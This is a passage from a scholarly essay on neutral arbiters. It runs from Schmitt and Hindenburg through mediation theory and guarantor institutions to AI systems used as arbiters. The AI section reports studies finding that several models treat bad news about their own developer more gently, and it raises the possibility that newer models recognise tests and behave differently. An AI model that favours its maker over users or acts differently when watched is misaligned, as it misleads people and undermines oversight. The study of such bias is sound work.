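On one reading, Schmitt wanted a strong president to keep the Nazis out, and there is good evidence for this. In *Legality and Legitimacy*, which he finished on 10 July 1932, he argued that a constitution should not give its enemies an equal chance to abolish it. On 19 July a newspaper printed an extract in which he warned that anyone who helped the Nazis to a majority was acting foolishly and would put Germany at their mercy. Vita claims that in these years he spoke of the danger from the Communists, not of a Nazi dictatorship, but the extract counts against this.

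His work on the Prussian case is harder to explain on this reading, because the coup removed the strongest republican government in the country. A defender can answer that the Nazis and the Centre together had enough seats to form the next Prussian government, and that a federal commissioner would then keep the police out of Nazi hands, as Brüning had hoped. But this safeguard depended on who controlled the federal government, and the Nazis took control of it in January 1933. Hermann Göring took charge of the Prussian police, and Vinx quotes Joseph Goebbels' joke that Papen had purged the state so thoroughly that the Nazis had nothing left to do.

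On the other reading, Schmitt wanted to replace the Weimar constitution. Beaud (2015), in *Carl Schmitt face à Weimar de la Verfassungslehre au Hüter der Verfassung*, restates two claims from an earlier book. The first is that Schmitt did everything he could to stop the Nazis from taking power, so his conversion in April 1933 was opportunistic. The second is that Schmitt wanted an authoritarian system in which the president came first, and did not want to save parliamentary democracy. Beaud calls this system a German "counter-constitution". He developed the second claim partly in reply to objections from Pasquale Pasquino and Günter Maschke, which he says treat Schmitt as the misunderstood saviour of Weimar.

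The two readings conflict less than they seem to, since a person can oppose both Hitler and parliament. Beaud's reading explains more of the evidence because it accounts for both the newspaper warning and the Prussian case. It also fits the end of *Legality and Legitimacy*, where Schmitt proposed to rescue the second part of the constitution, on basic rights and duties, and develop it on its own terms. He was much less interested in rescuing the first part, which set up the parliamentary system.

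Schmitt's writing from 1933 on shows how little he was attached to a neutral arbiter, though it cannot prove what he had wanted in 1932. He joined the Nazi party in the spring of 1933. In *State, Movement, People*, published that year, he described a political order in which the party led both the state and the people. When the new government suspended Kelsen from his chair at Cologne, Schmitt, who had just joined the same faculty, refused to sign his colleagues' letter of support.

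On 1 August 1934 Schmitt published "The Führer Protects the Law" in the *Deutsche Juristen-Zeitung*, exactly two years after his defence of the Prussian decree had appeared there. Hitler had just had dozens of political opponents and rivals murdered, including Schleicher, and Schmitt argued that a true leader is always also a judge. He thus gave up his 1931 distinction between a neutral third and a higher third.

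After the war Schmitt described *Legality and Legitimacy* as a desperate attempt to save the Weimar constitution's last chance, by which he meant the presidential system. So even his own defence supports Beaud's view of what he thought was worth saving.

### What one president can prove

Hindenburg's office had every feature that Schmitt thought would make a president neutral, including direct election and the oath, but Hindenburg still took sides. This one case is enough to show that those features do not guarantee neutrality.

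Hindenburg's case cannot show that elected presidents usually take sides. He was old, hostile to the left and surrounded by people who agreed with him, and Falter thinks that Wilhelm Marx would not have dismissed Brüning so easily or appointed Papen at all. The circumstances were also extreme. After July 1932 the Nazis and the Communists held 319 of the 608 seats in the Reichstag, and any president would have had to choose between governments that most deputies opposed. Before 1930, when coalitions could still find majorities, Hindenburg had behaved much more like an arbiter.

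If Falter is right about Wilhelm Marx, voters could have chosen a better arbiter in 1925, but by April 1932 their choices were Hindenburg, Hitler and Thälmann.

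## Whether an arbiter with power can stay neutral

Hindenburg may simply have been a bad choice of arbiter. A more general argument, parts of which appear in Kelsen, holds that any arbiter with real power will end up taking sides. It has four premises:

1. To end a conflict that the parties will not settle themselves, the arbiter must be able to impose an outcome.
2. Every outcome helps one side more than the other.
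3. Each side therefore gains by capturing the office, which means controlling the arbiter or at least influencing him.
4. The holder acquires an interest in keeping the office, so he favours whoever can help him keep it.

If the argument works, any arbiter strong enough to end conflicts is also worth capturing, and so will not stay neutral. This would rule out kings, colleges and courts as well as presidents.

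### Intention, procedure and effect

Schmitt counted eight senses of "neutral", but this argument depends on a simpler division:

- **Neutral intention:** the arbiter does not want either side to win.
- **Neutral procedure:** he treats both sides alike, and would have given the same answer if they had swapped places.
- **Neutral effect:** his decision leaves neither side better off than the other.

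An arbiter can act more or less impartially than they feel. A judge who hopes that a landlord will lose can still apply the lease correctly, and a president who sincerely wants to be fair may hear only one side.

The claim that every outcome helps one side is about effects, and it is slightly too strong. If a deadlock stops the payment of pensions, ending it on almost any terms may help both the ministers and the deputies. But some terms will suit the ministers better and others the deputies, so they still have reason to dispute the terms.

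Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, measure neutral effect by approval. They call an AI system's answer to a political question neutral if both sides approve of it equally and no other answer wins higher equal approval. Answers that gave each side a paragraph often came close to this standard. A ruling can seldom give something to each side in this way, because a president, for example, either dissolves a chamber or leaves it sitting.

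An unequal effect does not prove that the arbiter was partial. A court that enforces a debt helps the creditor, but it would have helped the debtor if he had been the one owed money. The case against neutral guardians therefore depends on the premises about capture and self-interest.

The argument also assumes that an arbiter must impose an outcome, which is not always true. He can order an election, bring the parties together or tell each something about the other, and leave the decision to them or to the voters. This works only if they then reach a decision. It is less useful when the dispute is about what the constitution means, because someone has to settle the meaning.

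In Bangladesh, a governing party influenced the choice of arbiter without changing the office itself. From 1996 the constitution required a non-party caretaker government to run each general election, normally under the most recently retired chief justice. In 2004 the governing party raised the retirement age for judges from 65 to 67, which put a judge whom the opposition considered a partisan of the government in line to lead the next caretaker government. After violent protests he declined the post, and in January 2007 the president declared an emergency with the army's backing. The election took place almost two years late.

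A party that captures the office, however, must expect its opponents to do the same when they win. Two parties that regularly alternate in power may therefore both do better with an arbiter neither controls. They can agree to this most easily before anyone knows who will win the next election. The agreement is harder to keep afterwards, when the winner knows which rulings it wants.

An arbiter's wish to keep his office can even help neutrality if both sides have to agree to renew or dismiss him. He then has a reason not to offend either, although he may avoid every hard decision. If a single party can decide, he has a reason to please it. An arbiter whose job is secure can also take sides. Pedro II held the Brazilian throne for life and still chose a government in 1868 to suit his war policy.

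The argument therefore shows that a powerful arbiter will be under constant pressure to take sides, but not that he must give in to it.

### The mediator who wants only peace

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2002), a working paper that became a journal article in 2003, gives a reason to doubt the common assumption that parties trust an arbiter more the more neutral he is. Kydd's model treats mediation as "cheap talk", meaning messages that do not in themselves leave the sender better or worse off. A mediator tells one side how willing the other is to fight, and that side decides whether to believe her.

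An example with invented numbers shows how the problem arises. Side A can press a demand against side B or drop it. If A presses and B yields, A gains 10. If B fights, A loses 20. If A drops the demand, nothing changes. The mediator has seen a sign of B's resolve that A has not:

| Sign | How often | Risk of war if A presses | A's average result from pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Two thirds of cases | 5% | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = +8.5 |
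| Bad | One third of cases | 80% | 0.20 × 10 − 0.80 × 20 = −14 |
| Unknown to A | | 30% | 0.70 × 10 − 0.30 × 20 = +1 |

Without advice, A presses because it expects to gain 1 on average, so the risk of war is 30 per cent. If the mediator told the truth and A believed her, A would press only after a good sign. The risk of war would fall to about 3 per cent, and A's average gain would rise to about 5.7.

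A mediator who cares only about peace cannot give A a credible warning. Even after a good sign, pressing the demand carries a 5 per cent risk of war and dropping it carries none, so she warns A whether the sign is good or bad. A knows this, learns nothing from the warning and presses anyway.

Now suppose she also wants A to succeed and counts a war as a loss of 20. She will honestly encourage A after a good sign if B's yielding is worth more than about 1 to her, a tenth of what it is worth to A. She will honestly warn A after a bad sign unless B's yielding is worth more than 80 to her. So a mild bias towards A makes her believable, but an extreme one would make her push A into a war that A would rather avoid. Kydd finds the same two limits in his full model, where A chooses how much to demand and the mediator's information may be wrong.

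He illustrates the result with two attempts at mediation. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, sent word to the Argentine president that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. This was true, but the Argentines did not believe it, and Haig admitted that his sympathies were with the British. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Slobodan Milošević to accept a deal over Kosovo by warning of a NATO invasion. Russia was on Serbia's side, so its warning was credible. The comparison is only suggestive, because NATO had been bombing Serbia for more than two months and Milošević had other evidence of its resolve.

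B may accept a mediator who favours A, because refusing one can look like an attempt to hide weakness. But a believable mediator can also make war more likely. If A's losses from a war were 30 instead of 20, an uninformed A would drop its demand and there would be no war. An honest mediator would encourage A to press its demand after a good sign, which would bring back a 3 per cent risk of war.

Kydd's result depends on what the parties are unsure about. He notes that when both sides are unsure about the effects of an agreement, they may believe an unbiased expert, since neither the expert nor the parties gain from a lie. A mediator who expects to work again may also tell the truth to protect her reputation. Reputation is an imperfect safeguard, because if one side heeds a warning and backs down, nobody finds out whether the other would have fought.

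Later work narrowed the result further. In a 2006 article he found that unbiased mediators were better placed to build trust between parties who doubt each other's good faith. The political scientist Robert Rauchhaus reported the same year that impartial mediators generally outperformed biased ones. Scholars still disagree about how often bias helps.

Kydd's mediator can only provide information, whereas a president can dissolve a chamber whether or not its members believe him. But presidents also mediate between party leaders, and then, like Kydd's mediator, they need to be believed. If everyone knows that a president dreads an early election, each leader has a reason to doubt his warning that the others will not give way.

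### Four heads of state

Several countries have given a head of state some of the neutral power's work since 1945. These four cases differ in how the office was filled and in what its holder could do:

| Head of state | Chosen by | Power used | What his opponents could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles de Gaulle, France, 1962 | About 80,000 electors, mostly local councillors | Dissolution and a referendum | Win the vote |
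| Frank-Walter Steinmeier, Germany, 2017–18 | Members of the federal parliament and an equal number of state delegates | Persuasion | Refuse to form a coalition |
| Sergio Mattarella, Italy, 2018 | Parliament and regional delegates | Refusal to appoint a minister | Propose somebody else |
| Karol Nawrocki, Poland, 2025–26 | The voters | Veto | Override him with three fifths of the votes in the lower house, or change the bill |

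Under Article 5 of the French constitution of 1958, the president sees that the constitution is respected and ensures, "by his arbitration", that the public authorities function properly. Michel Debré, who led the drafting, said that the president's only power was to call on another power, such as parliament, the constitutional council or the voters. That role is close to what Schmitt meant by a neutral third. But the president also appointed the prime minister, and Article 16 gave him full emergency powers.

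In 1962 de Gaulle wanted future presidents to be directly elected. The constitution's amendment procedure required the consent of both chambers, but he bypassed them and called a referendum. The National Assembly voted out Georges Pompidou's government in protest. De Gaulle dissolved the Assembly, kept Pompidou in office during the campaign, and won both the referendum and the election.

The voters did decide, as Debré had said they should. But de Gaulle was a party to the dispute and had chosen the question, the date and the procedure. His best defence is that he also accepted defeat, resigning within hours of losing a referendum on the regions and the Senate in April 1969. An arbiter who stakes his office on a vote is accountable for the result, but voters are then judging him as well as the question on the ballot.

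West Germany's 1949 constitution made the president much weaker because of Weimar. He cannot rule by decree or command the army. Parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor, so parties that agree only on removing a chancellor cannot create the kind of power vacuum that Hindenburg filled. The president may dissolve parliament only if it fails to elect a chancellor by an absolute majority, or if a chancellor who has lost a vote of confidence asks him to.

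Steinmeier used this small reserve of power well. When coalition talks collapsed in November 2017, the Social Democrats had already announced they would go into opposition. He told the parties that they could not simply hand their responsibility back to the voters, and invited their leaders to talk. The Social Democrats joined a new government in March 2018. Steinmeier had been one of their leading politicians, so he fits Kydd's description of a mediator who gets his own side to make concessions. The Social Democrats also had other reasons to give way, including the prospect of a bad election result.

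In Italy, the Five Star Movement and the League agreed on a coalition in May 2018 and proposed Paolo Savona, a critic of the euro, as economy minister. President Sergio Mattarella accepted all the other ministers but refused Savona, because he thought the appointment would alarm investors and might lead Italy out of the euro. The Five Star leader, Luigi Di Maio, called for Mattarella's impeachment. Within days the two parties proposed another economy minister and moved Savona to European affairs, and Mattarella appointed their government.

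Mattarella was not neutral about the policy, since he would hardly have refused a minister for supporting the euro too strongly. His partial answer was that leaving the euro had not been a prominent issue in the campaign and that Italians should debate such a choice openly. His refusal also left the majority in control, since it could still form a government and could have raised the question of the euro later.

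Nawrocki has used the veto, which can only block legislation, in a partisan way. He took office on 6 August 2025 with the backing of Law and Justice, the main party opposed to Donald Tusk's government. By 30 November 2026 he had vetoed 55 bills, 20 in 2025 and 35 in 2026, according to Super Express' *Nawrocki zawetował już 55 ustaw!* (2026). The lower house tried to override him seven times and failed each time. According to RMF24's *Karol Nawrocki*, he has rejected about one bill in seven, and his vetoes make up a third of the 158 that Polish presidents have issued since 1989.

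Nawrocki does not claim to be passive. Money.pl's *Nazywają mnie wetomatem* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he told voters he had signed 245 laws but was not the government's notary. He has also said that his campaign promises guide his decisions. Keeping those promises is a respectable democratic reason for a veto, but it does not make him neutral, because they helped him defeat the candidate of Tusk's party.

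Some of Nawrocki's vetoes raise constitutional questions. In November 2026 he rejected a law on the status of judges appointed since 2018, arguing that a statute could not call their appointments into question collectively. Others concern ordinary policy, such as abortion, income tax and the levy on sugary drinks. In October he vetoed changes to the election law because he thought they would weaken competition before the next election. A spokeswoman for Tusk's party replied that no party would have gained from annual changes to the number of seats in each district, according to Radio Zachód's *Karol Nawrocki zawetował trzy ustawy*. Each side accused the other of interfering with the election rules, and both had a stake in the election.

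The veto has not given Nawrocki control of the government. After he rejected a law on EU defence loans in March 2026, ministers arranged to use the money through a state bank and an existing military fund. He has also signed bills that parliament amended after he vetoed earlier versions. Poland's constitution does not let him veto the budget, so he cannot use the veto to create the deadlock that Constant feared most.

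### Does direct election make presidents more partisan?

De Gaulle became more assertive as he prepared for direct election, and the directly elected Nawrocki is the most combative of the four. The method of election might explain this, since many people expect a popular mandate to make a president more active and his election more partisan.

In *Presidents with Prime Ministers* (2009), the political scientist Margit Tavits compared directly and indirectly elected presidents in parliamentary systems and found that direct election did not explain how active they were. According to Tavits, their activism depends on how strong parliament and the government are and which parties control them. Indirect elections can be just as divisive, because parties expect the presidency to help them in later elections. She did find that direct presidential elections reduce turnout at parliamentary elections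 by about seven percentage points.

In *Presidential activism and veto power in central and eastern Europe*, Köker (2017) found, by contrast, that directly elected presidents were more active than indirectly elected ones. He used statistics and interviews with politicians and officials to study vetoes and the formation of governments in nine democracies between 1990 and 2010. Magni-Berton (2013) suggests that a popular mandate gives a president a reason to influence the government but does not by itself give him the power to do it.

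Poland's record supports part of each view. Voters have elected every Polish president since 1990, so the method of election cannot explain the differences between them. TVN24's *Niezaprzeczalny rekord Karola Nawrockiego* counts 4 vetoes by Bronisław Komorowski in five years, and his own party led the government for nearly all of that time. This fits Tavits's emphasis on opportunity. But Lech Kaczyński issued only 18 vetoes, although his opponents governed for more than half of his presidency. Aleksander Kwaśniewski issued 35 in ten years. Nawrocki's rate of about 40 a year must therefore also reflect his own choices and more hostile politics.

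None of this directly measures partiality. A president might veto often because he rejects bad laws from every party, or rarely because his allies are in power, so Komorowski's four vetoes don't show that he was a better arbiter than Kaczyński. A stronger test is whether a president treats governments of his own party and of its opponents the same way, but many presidents never face both.

### What neutrality costs in strength

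The most obvious way to keep an arbiter neutral is to let him only block actions or send questions back to the voters. This prevents him from governing in place of the other powers, but he also cannot enact a budget when the legislature fails to pass one, and every veto favours those who prefer the existing law.

An arbiter who sends a question to the voters still chooses when to ask it. *Presidents, assembly dissolution and the electoral performance of prime ministers* examined 190 elections in eighteen European democracies. Where presidents had significant powers over dissolution, prime ministers allied with them gained about 5 per cent in votes and seats. This suggests that these presidents helped their allies hold elections at favourable times.

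A constitution can remove that discretion by making dissolution automatic. In Spain, if parliament has not chosen a prime minister within two months of the first vote on a candidate, the king must dissolve it. Because he can't choose the timing, he has nothing to offer either side. But the rule applies even when another week of talks might have produced a government, and the voters may return much the same parliament, as they did in 2016.

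An arbiter can also protect his standing, as Bagehot's monarch does, by staying out of most disputes and keeping his powers for emergencies. But people get used to an unused power and treat its revival as an attack. In December 2008 Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg said he could not in good conscience approve a law on euthanasia. Parliament responded by amending the constitution so that laws no longer needed his approval.

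A long single term frees the arbiter from having to please whoever could reappoint him, though he may still want to please whoever could give him his next job. South Africa's Public Protector, who investigates misconduct in government, serves seven years and cannot have a second term. President Jacob Zuma appointed Thuli Madonsela to the post in 2009. In 2014 she found that he should repay part of the public money spent on his private home, and the Constitutional Court upheld her order in 2016. But the same protection makes a poor appointment hard to correct. Parliament removed her successor, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, for misconduct and incompetence only in September 2023, a month before her term was due to end.

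Germany tries to keep its constitutional judges independent by limiting them to a single twelve-year term and having opposed parties choose them together. Each judge needs a two-thirds majority in one of the two chambers, so government and opposition usually have to agree. This tends to exclude open partisans, but it also gives each large party a veto. In July 2025 the governing coalition called off a vote on three candidates because many Christian Democrats would not support one of them, a nominee of the Social Democrats. She withdrew, and parliament filled the seats in September. An amendment of 2024 lets one chamber choose a judge if the other takes too long, which makes empty seats less likely but also reduces the need for agreement.

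Joint appointment can also let large parties share the offices between them and shut out everyone else. The arbiter may then be neutral between government and opposition but not between those parties and a new one.

### Dividing the guardian's work

If a single powerful guardian is too tempting to capture, a constitution can divide its work among several institutions. Mark Tushnet's *The new fourth branch* (2021) describes electoral commissions, anticorruption agencies and ombudsmen as a branch of government that protects constitutional democracy. He argues that the traditional three branches are not enough when parties run the government, because a party that controls both the legislature and the executive has little reason to use one to restrain the other.

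The legal theorist Tarunabh Khaitan calls many of these bodies guarantor institutions. In his account, each protects a particular constitutional rule that powerful people have the means and motive to break. An electoral commission is the standard example. The governing party would like to bend the election rules, and so would the opposition if it had the chance. A court can rule on an election but cannot organise one.

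This explains why guarantors need more than independence. They need expert staff and the means to do their work, such as counting votes or searching an office. They also need to answer to people who want the rule enforced, such as opposition parties and the press. Khaitan wants no party to control them, but does not expect them to be free of politics.

Dividing an arbiter's powers among several bodies makes each one less valuable to capture, because controlling the electoral commission does not give a party control of the auditors. It also makes it easier to judge whether a body follows neutral procedure, because each has a narrower task. Observers can compare an electoral commission's count with their own, for example.

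The drawback is that each guardian sees only part of the problem. An anticorruption agency may pursue a minister without considering whether the prosecution will bring down the only possible coalition. Specialists also tend to overrate the importance of their own mission. And a captured guarantor can do more harm than having no guarantor, because its approval makes a rigged election look fair.

Governments can weaken guarantors by changing who appoints them. In March 2023 India's Supreme Court ruled that the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice should choose the election commissioners until parliament legislated on appointments. In December parliament passed a law that replaced the chief justice with a minister chosen by the prime minister, which gave the government two of the three votes. Bhatia (2023) argues in *The Indian Constitution through the Lens of Power*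 that the constitution's design tends to shift power towards the central executive and away from independent guarantors.

Sri Lanka tried to solve this problem in 2001 by creating a Constitutional Council to control appointments to the other independent bodies. Anyone who wanted to control those bodies then had a reason to capture or disable the council. When most of its members' terms ended in 2005, the small parties failed to agree on a nominee, and the president left the other seats empty as well. He then filled posts on the independent commissions himself.

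Guarantors like Kelsen's court, even if they all worked, could not settle a budget dispute in which nobody has broken a rule. Somebody must still be able to dismiss the ministers or call an election, unless the constitution makes one of these happen automatically.

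## AI systems as impartial arbiters

An AI system has no estate to protect, no political party and no election to win, so some of the usual ways of capturing an arbiter don't work on it. But the company or state that trains the system can change it and may be a party to the dispute. So far, organisations have used or proposed AI arbiters for contracts, public tenders and disagreements within teams, rather than for conflicts between the powers of a state.

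### What the systems decide

| System | What it decides | What it only recommends | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator (2025) | How to organise the claims and evidence | An award, which it drafts | The human arbitrator who issues the award |
| Diella, Albania's AI "minister" (2025) | Who wins public tenders, under the government's plan | Nothing, if the government carries out the plan | The prime minister, whom a decree made responsible for running it |
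| Spritz, an experimental chat mediator (2026) | When to interrupt a discussion and how to summarise each view | Nothing about the outcome | The team, which makes the decision |

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private arbitration, introduced an AI system that drafts awards in construction disputes. Both sides must agree to use it, and they argue the case entirely in writing. A human arbitrator reviews the draft and issues the award, so the system doesn't formally decide who wins, but its practical influence depends on how often the arbitrator changes its drafts. An arbitrator who accepts nearly all of them is in effect letting the system decide, while remaining responsible for the awards. The losing side has little recourse, since American courts set awards aside only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or "evident partiality" in the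 arbitrator.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system, as his minister for public procurement and said it would gradually take over awarding government contracts. He did not explain which officials would check its choices. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, see the appointment as a sign of a common belief that people in power bring relationships and interests to their work, while AI systems do not. But Rama leads a party, and firms that support it may bid for contracts, so the system's lack of personal ties is weak protection against favoritism if the person who runs it has such ties.

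*Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (Cheng, Chung and colleagues, 2026) introduces Spritz, a program for group chats. Spritz checks recent messages for signs that members are using a word in different senses or want different things. When it detects either, it pauses the discussion, questions each member in private and posts an anonymous summary of their views. It has no vote, but a mediator can still influence the result by choosing when to interrupt and how to describe each side.

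### Which of Constant's conditions a machine can meet

Writers on AI usually compare AI systems with judges and mediators. Caputo (2026), for example, argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that a model resembles a judge because both extend past patterns to new cases, the judge from precedents and the model from training data. Caputo does not make the comparisons with Constant's king and Schmitt's president that follow.

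The easiest of Constant's six conditions to meet is that the arbiter must not punish. A developer can limit a system to drafting awards of money. Whether the system stands outside the active powers depends on who runs it. The arbitration association is neither a builder nor a client, but the Albanian government is the buyer in every tender that Diella would decide. Diella would also do the work of the officials it replaced, which Constant's neutral power must never do.

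Permanence is harder to achieve with an AI arbiter, because companies replace their models often and can change a model's standing instructions overnight. Two identical disputes a month apart may therefore go to, in effect, different arbiters, and a party that expects a more favorable version has a reason to delay.

Constant's condition about interest doesn't transfer well to machines. A model can favour a side without gaining anything, because its training may have made some answers more likely than others. Someone therefore has to test how the system treats each side, since asking what it wants, if it wants anything, is not enough to establish that it is impartial.

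### Loyalty to the developer

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models treat bad news about their own developer more gently than bad news about other companies. They gave three models from each of seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 question templates. Some templates asked whether a story was accurate, and others whether it was a reason to boycott the company or change its leadership. Other models then graded the tone, substance and completeness of each answer on a five-point scale.

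Finke and Casper allowed for the average effect of each model, story, question and grader, because some models are mild about everyone and some companies have worse scandals. Their measure of partiality is the extra favour that a company's models show it. A score of 1 would mean that the models were wholly favourable to their own company and wholly unfavourable to all the others, and 0 would mean no special treatment.

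The models from xAI (0.148), DeepSeek (0.082), Anthropic (0.047) and OpenAI (0.036) were partial. If these models were impartial, chance would produce effects this large less than once in 100,000 trials. The scores for Alibaba, Meta and Google were too close to zero to count as evidence of partiality.

In one example, a user gave Grok 4.3, xAI's model, a blog post about Grok consulting posts by Elon Musk, xAI's founder, before answering a question on Israel and Gaza. The user asked what to do about xAI. Grok 4.3 recommended no change and counted the company's quick response in the company's favour.

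The scores look small, but Finke and Casper point out that a model scoring anywhere near 1 would be unusable. Even a slight tilt could decide a close case. But the graders measured how favourable an answer was, not whether it was true, and the models were discussing news rather than deciding disputes. The study also included few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Four companies' models showed partiality, and in each case the newest of the company's three models was the least partial. This may be real progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test and behave differently when they do. Anthropic's models questioned whether a story was genuine in 22 per cent of answers about Anthropic and 9 per cent of answers about other companies.

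Finke and Casper do not know what caused the partiality. A company may have trained it in deliberately or by accident, for instance by using its own employees' writing as training data. They also consider whether a model might have developed the tendency by itself to protect its own position. The cause matters for correcting the bias, but a customer in a dispute with the developer is at the same disadvantage regardless.

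Two of Anthropic's models sometimes told the user that Anthropic had made them and advised some scepticism. One cited its "obvious conflict of interest" and refused to say whether to boycott Anthropic, much as a judge might withdraw from a case. Disclosure alone is less useful, since the user still has to guess how much to discount the answer. An arbitration service could instead switch to another company's model whenever its usual model's developer was involved in a dispute, although AI companies also invest in one another. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic.

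### What the developers' rules promise

Several developers have published rules or statements about neutrality. The table lists those that Finke and Casper quote or describe, alongside the partiality they measured.

| Developer | Published position | Partiality |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The assistant must not steer users towards an agenda of its own, whether by hiding facts, by selective emphasis or by refusing to discuss controversial topics. | 0.036 |
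| Anthropic | Its model, Claude, should by default be even-handed on political and social topics, and should not privilege Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help users. | 0.047 |
| xAI | Its model should be "maximally truth-seeking" and "politically neutral". | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | The technology itself is neutral, and the company uses algorithms and human reviewers to reduce bias. | 0.082 |
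| Meta | It tries to reduce political bias. | −0.003 |
| Google and Alibaba | Finke and Casper found no statement about manipulation or conflicts of interest. | −0.011 and 0.004 |

OpenAI's rule is the broadest, because it covers every subject and treats silence as a possible form of steering. Anthropic's rules also tell Claude to be cautious about causing the company legal, financial or reputational harm through its own actions. Finke and Casper think this conflicts with even-handedness, and that Claude often resolves the conflict in Anthropic's favour. Read narrowly, the caution is compatible with even-handedness, since Claude doesn't cause a scandal by describing it accurately. But a model can easily extend caution about its own conduct to criticism of its maker.

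Seven companies are too few to show whether published rules help. Still, the four companies whose models showed partiality had all made some public commitment to neutrality, truth-seeking or fairness, while Google and Alibaba had made none and their models showed no partiality. Finke and Casper want developers to add an explicit rule that a model must be impartial towards its manufacturer.

Such a rule would bind only as long as the company kept it. In February 2025 xAI's head of engineering acknowledged that somebody had changed Grok's instructions to exclude sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Governments can also put pressure on companies over their rules. Stray and colleagues note that in July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors. A developer that wants federal contracts therefore has a reason to care what the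 current administration considers neutral.

The rules also suit mediation better than arbitration. OpenAI wants users to form their own opinions, which is compatible with a mediator leaving the decision to the parties, but an arbitrator has to reach a conclusion that one of them will dislike.

### Neutrality as equal approval

Developers can claim that a model is neutral without saying how to test the claim. To apply their standard of equal approval, Stray and colleagues recruited 7,434 Americans and chose 20 disputes about values, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each dispute, they took ten questions, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan, from posts on the discussion site Reddit.

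The researchers collected ordinary answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. They also had GPT write one answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each. Participants gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The table shows average approval across all 20 issues, from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

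| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answer came closest to the standard on 12 of the 20 issues, and people generally approved of it only slightly less than of an answer for their own side. Equal approval alone isn't enough to meet the standard. The two sides approved of Grok's ordinary answers almost equally, but on nearly every issue some other answer pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. Balance reduced approval more on some issues. On abortion, conservative participants' approval fell by 26 per cent when they read a balanced answer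 instead of one for their own side. One opponent of school vouchers complained that the question did not have two sides.

The definition does not require an answer to be true, since people may approve equally of a wrong one. Stray and colleagues chose disputes about values partly for this reason. They expect readers on each side to punish misleading arguments from the other side, but they have not tested this.

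It also ignores differences in power. Critics of formal equality argue that treating a strong and a weak group alike preserves the strong group's advantage. Stray and colleagues reply that a small minority's approval counts as much as a large majority's, and that people often disagree about which side is more powerful. The first reply doesn't apply to a weak group that is also large, such as tenants in a city with a few big landlords.

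Somebody must also decide who counts as a side, the difficulty Schmitt saw in treating all groups alike. Stray and colleagues suggest a method that picks a fixed number of representative positions and guarantees a place to any group that is large and united enough. The group needs a quarter of the population if there are four positions and a tenth if there are ten. Whoever chooses the number therefore decides whether a united minority of 15 per cent is guaranteed a place.

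The study takes the view that neutrality is meant to keep both sides' trust, citing Kydd among others, although his model shows that a mildly biased mediator can be more credible than a neutral one. Its participants were judging answers to other people's questions, and someone who has just lost a case may be much less generous to the arbiter.

### From translating to advising

In June 2025, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues asked 488 Germans to imagine a dispute between a landlord and a tenant (*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, 2026). The landlord and tenant each took advice from an AI system, failed to agree and went to court, where another AI system mediated without a human judge.

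Respondents most often mentioned the risk that the system would make mistakes, followed by the lack of a human element, such as empathy or a judge's feel for the case. The main benefits they named were saving time and money. Only a minority mentioned more neutral decisions, though neutrality is supposed to be the advantage of an AI arbiter. Asked whether the benefits of AI mediation outweighed the risks, respondents gave an average answer of 3.28 out of 5, slightly above the midpoint.

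Respondents who thought AI recommendations were fair were more willing to accept the risks. How fair respondents thought German courts were made no measurable difference to that willingness. The second finding counts against the idea that distrust of human judges makes people more willing to accept AI, at least in a country where respondents rated the courts slightly fairer than AI.

The 12 students who tried the program Spritz valued its neutrality. Cheng and colleagues put them in groups of three, assigned them conflicting priorities and gave them 15 minutes to divide ten points among repairs, a business pitch and user research. Afterwards the students described Spritz as a secretary, a listener or a moderator. Some thought it was easier to give way when a machine prompted them than when a teammate demanded it.

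The students then imagined other roles for the program. Translating technical language seemed compatible with neutrality, because the program would still be helping members understand one another. They were less comfortable with the program recommending an option or challenging the team's views. One said an AI system should not have views of its own because it cannot take responsibility for what it says. Another expected members in a deadlock to dismiss its judgment as "not understanding the situation".

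This is weak evidence, since the disagreement was scripted and the students never tried the advising and challenging roles. But a machine that moves from translating to advising takes the same path as Schmitt's wage arbitrator, who began as an honest broker, and it has less standing to make people listen. Cheng and colleagues do not make this comparison. Unlike a president who proposes a compromise, a program will not have to live with the political consequences.

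### The case for machines and the choices they hide

Leibo and colleagues make a practical case for AI arbiters, which can be cheaper and faster than people and may help when the parties can't find a human they both accept. Developers could also design them so that outsiders can inspect how they reach decisions. A well-tested system might treat similar cases more consistently than many different human arbitrators would, provided that small changes in wording don't change its answers.

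This argument is strong when applied to small disputes in which the alternative is no hearing at all. A subcontractor who is owed a few thousand dollars may reasonably prefer a quick, imperfect ruling to an expensive lawsuit.

The main objection is that a technical procedure can hide a choice between values. Suppose two firms bid for a public contract and receive these marks out of 100:

| | Price | Past performance | Total if price counts 60% | Total if price counts 80% |
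|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 80 | 95 | 86 | 83 |
| Firm B | 90 | 70 | 82 | 86 |

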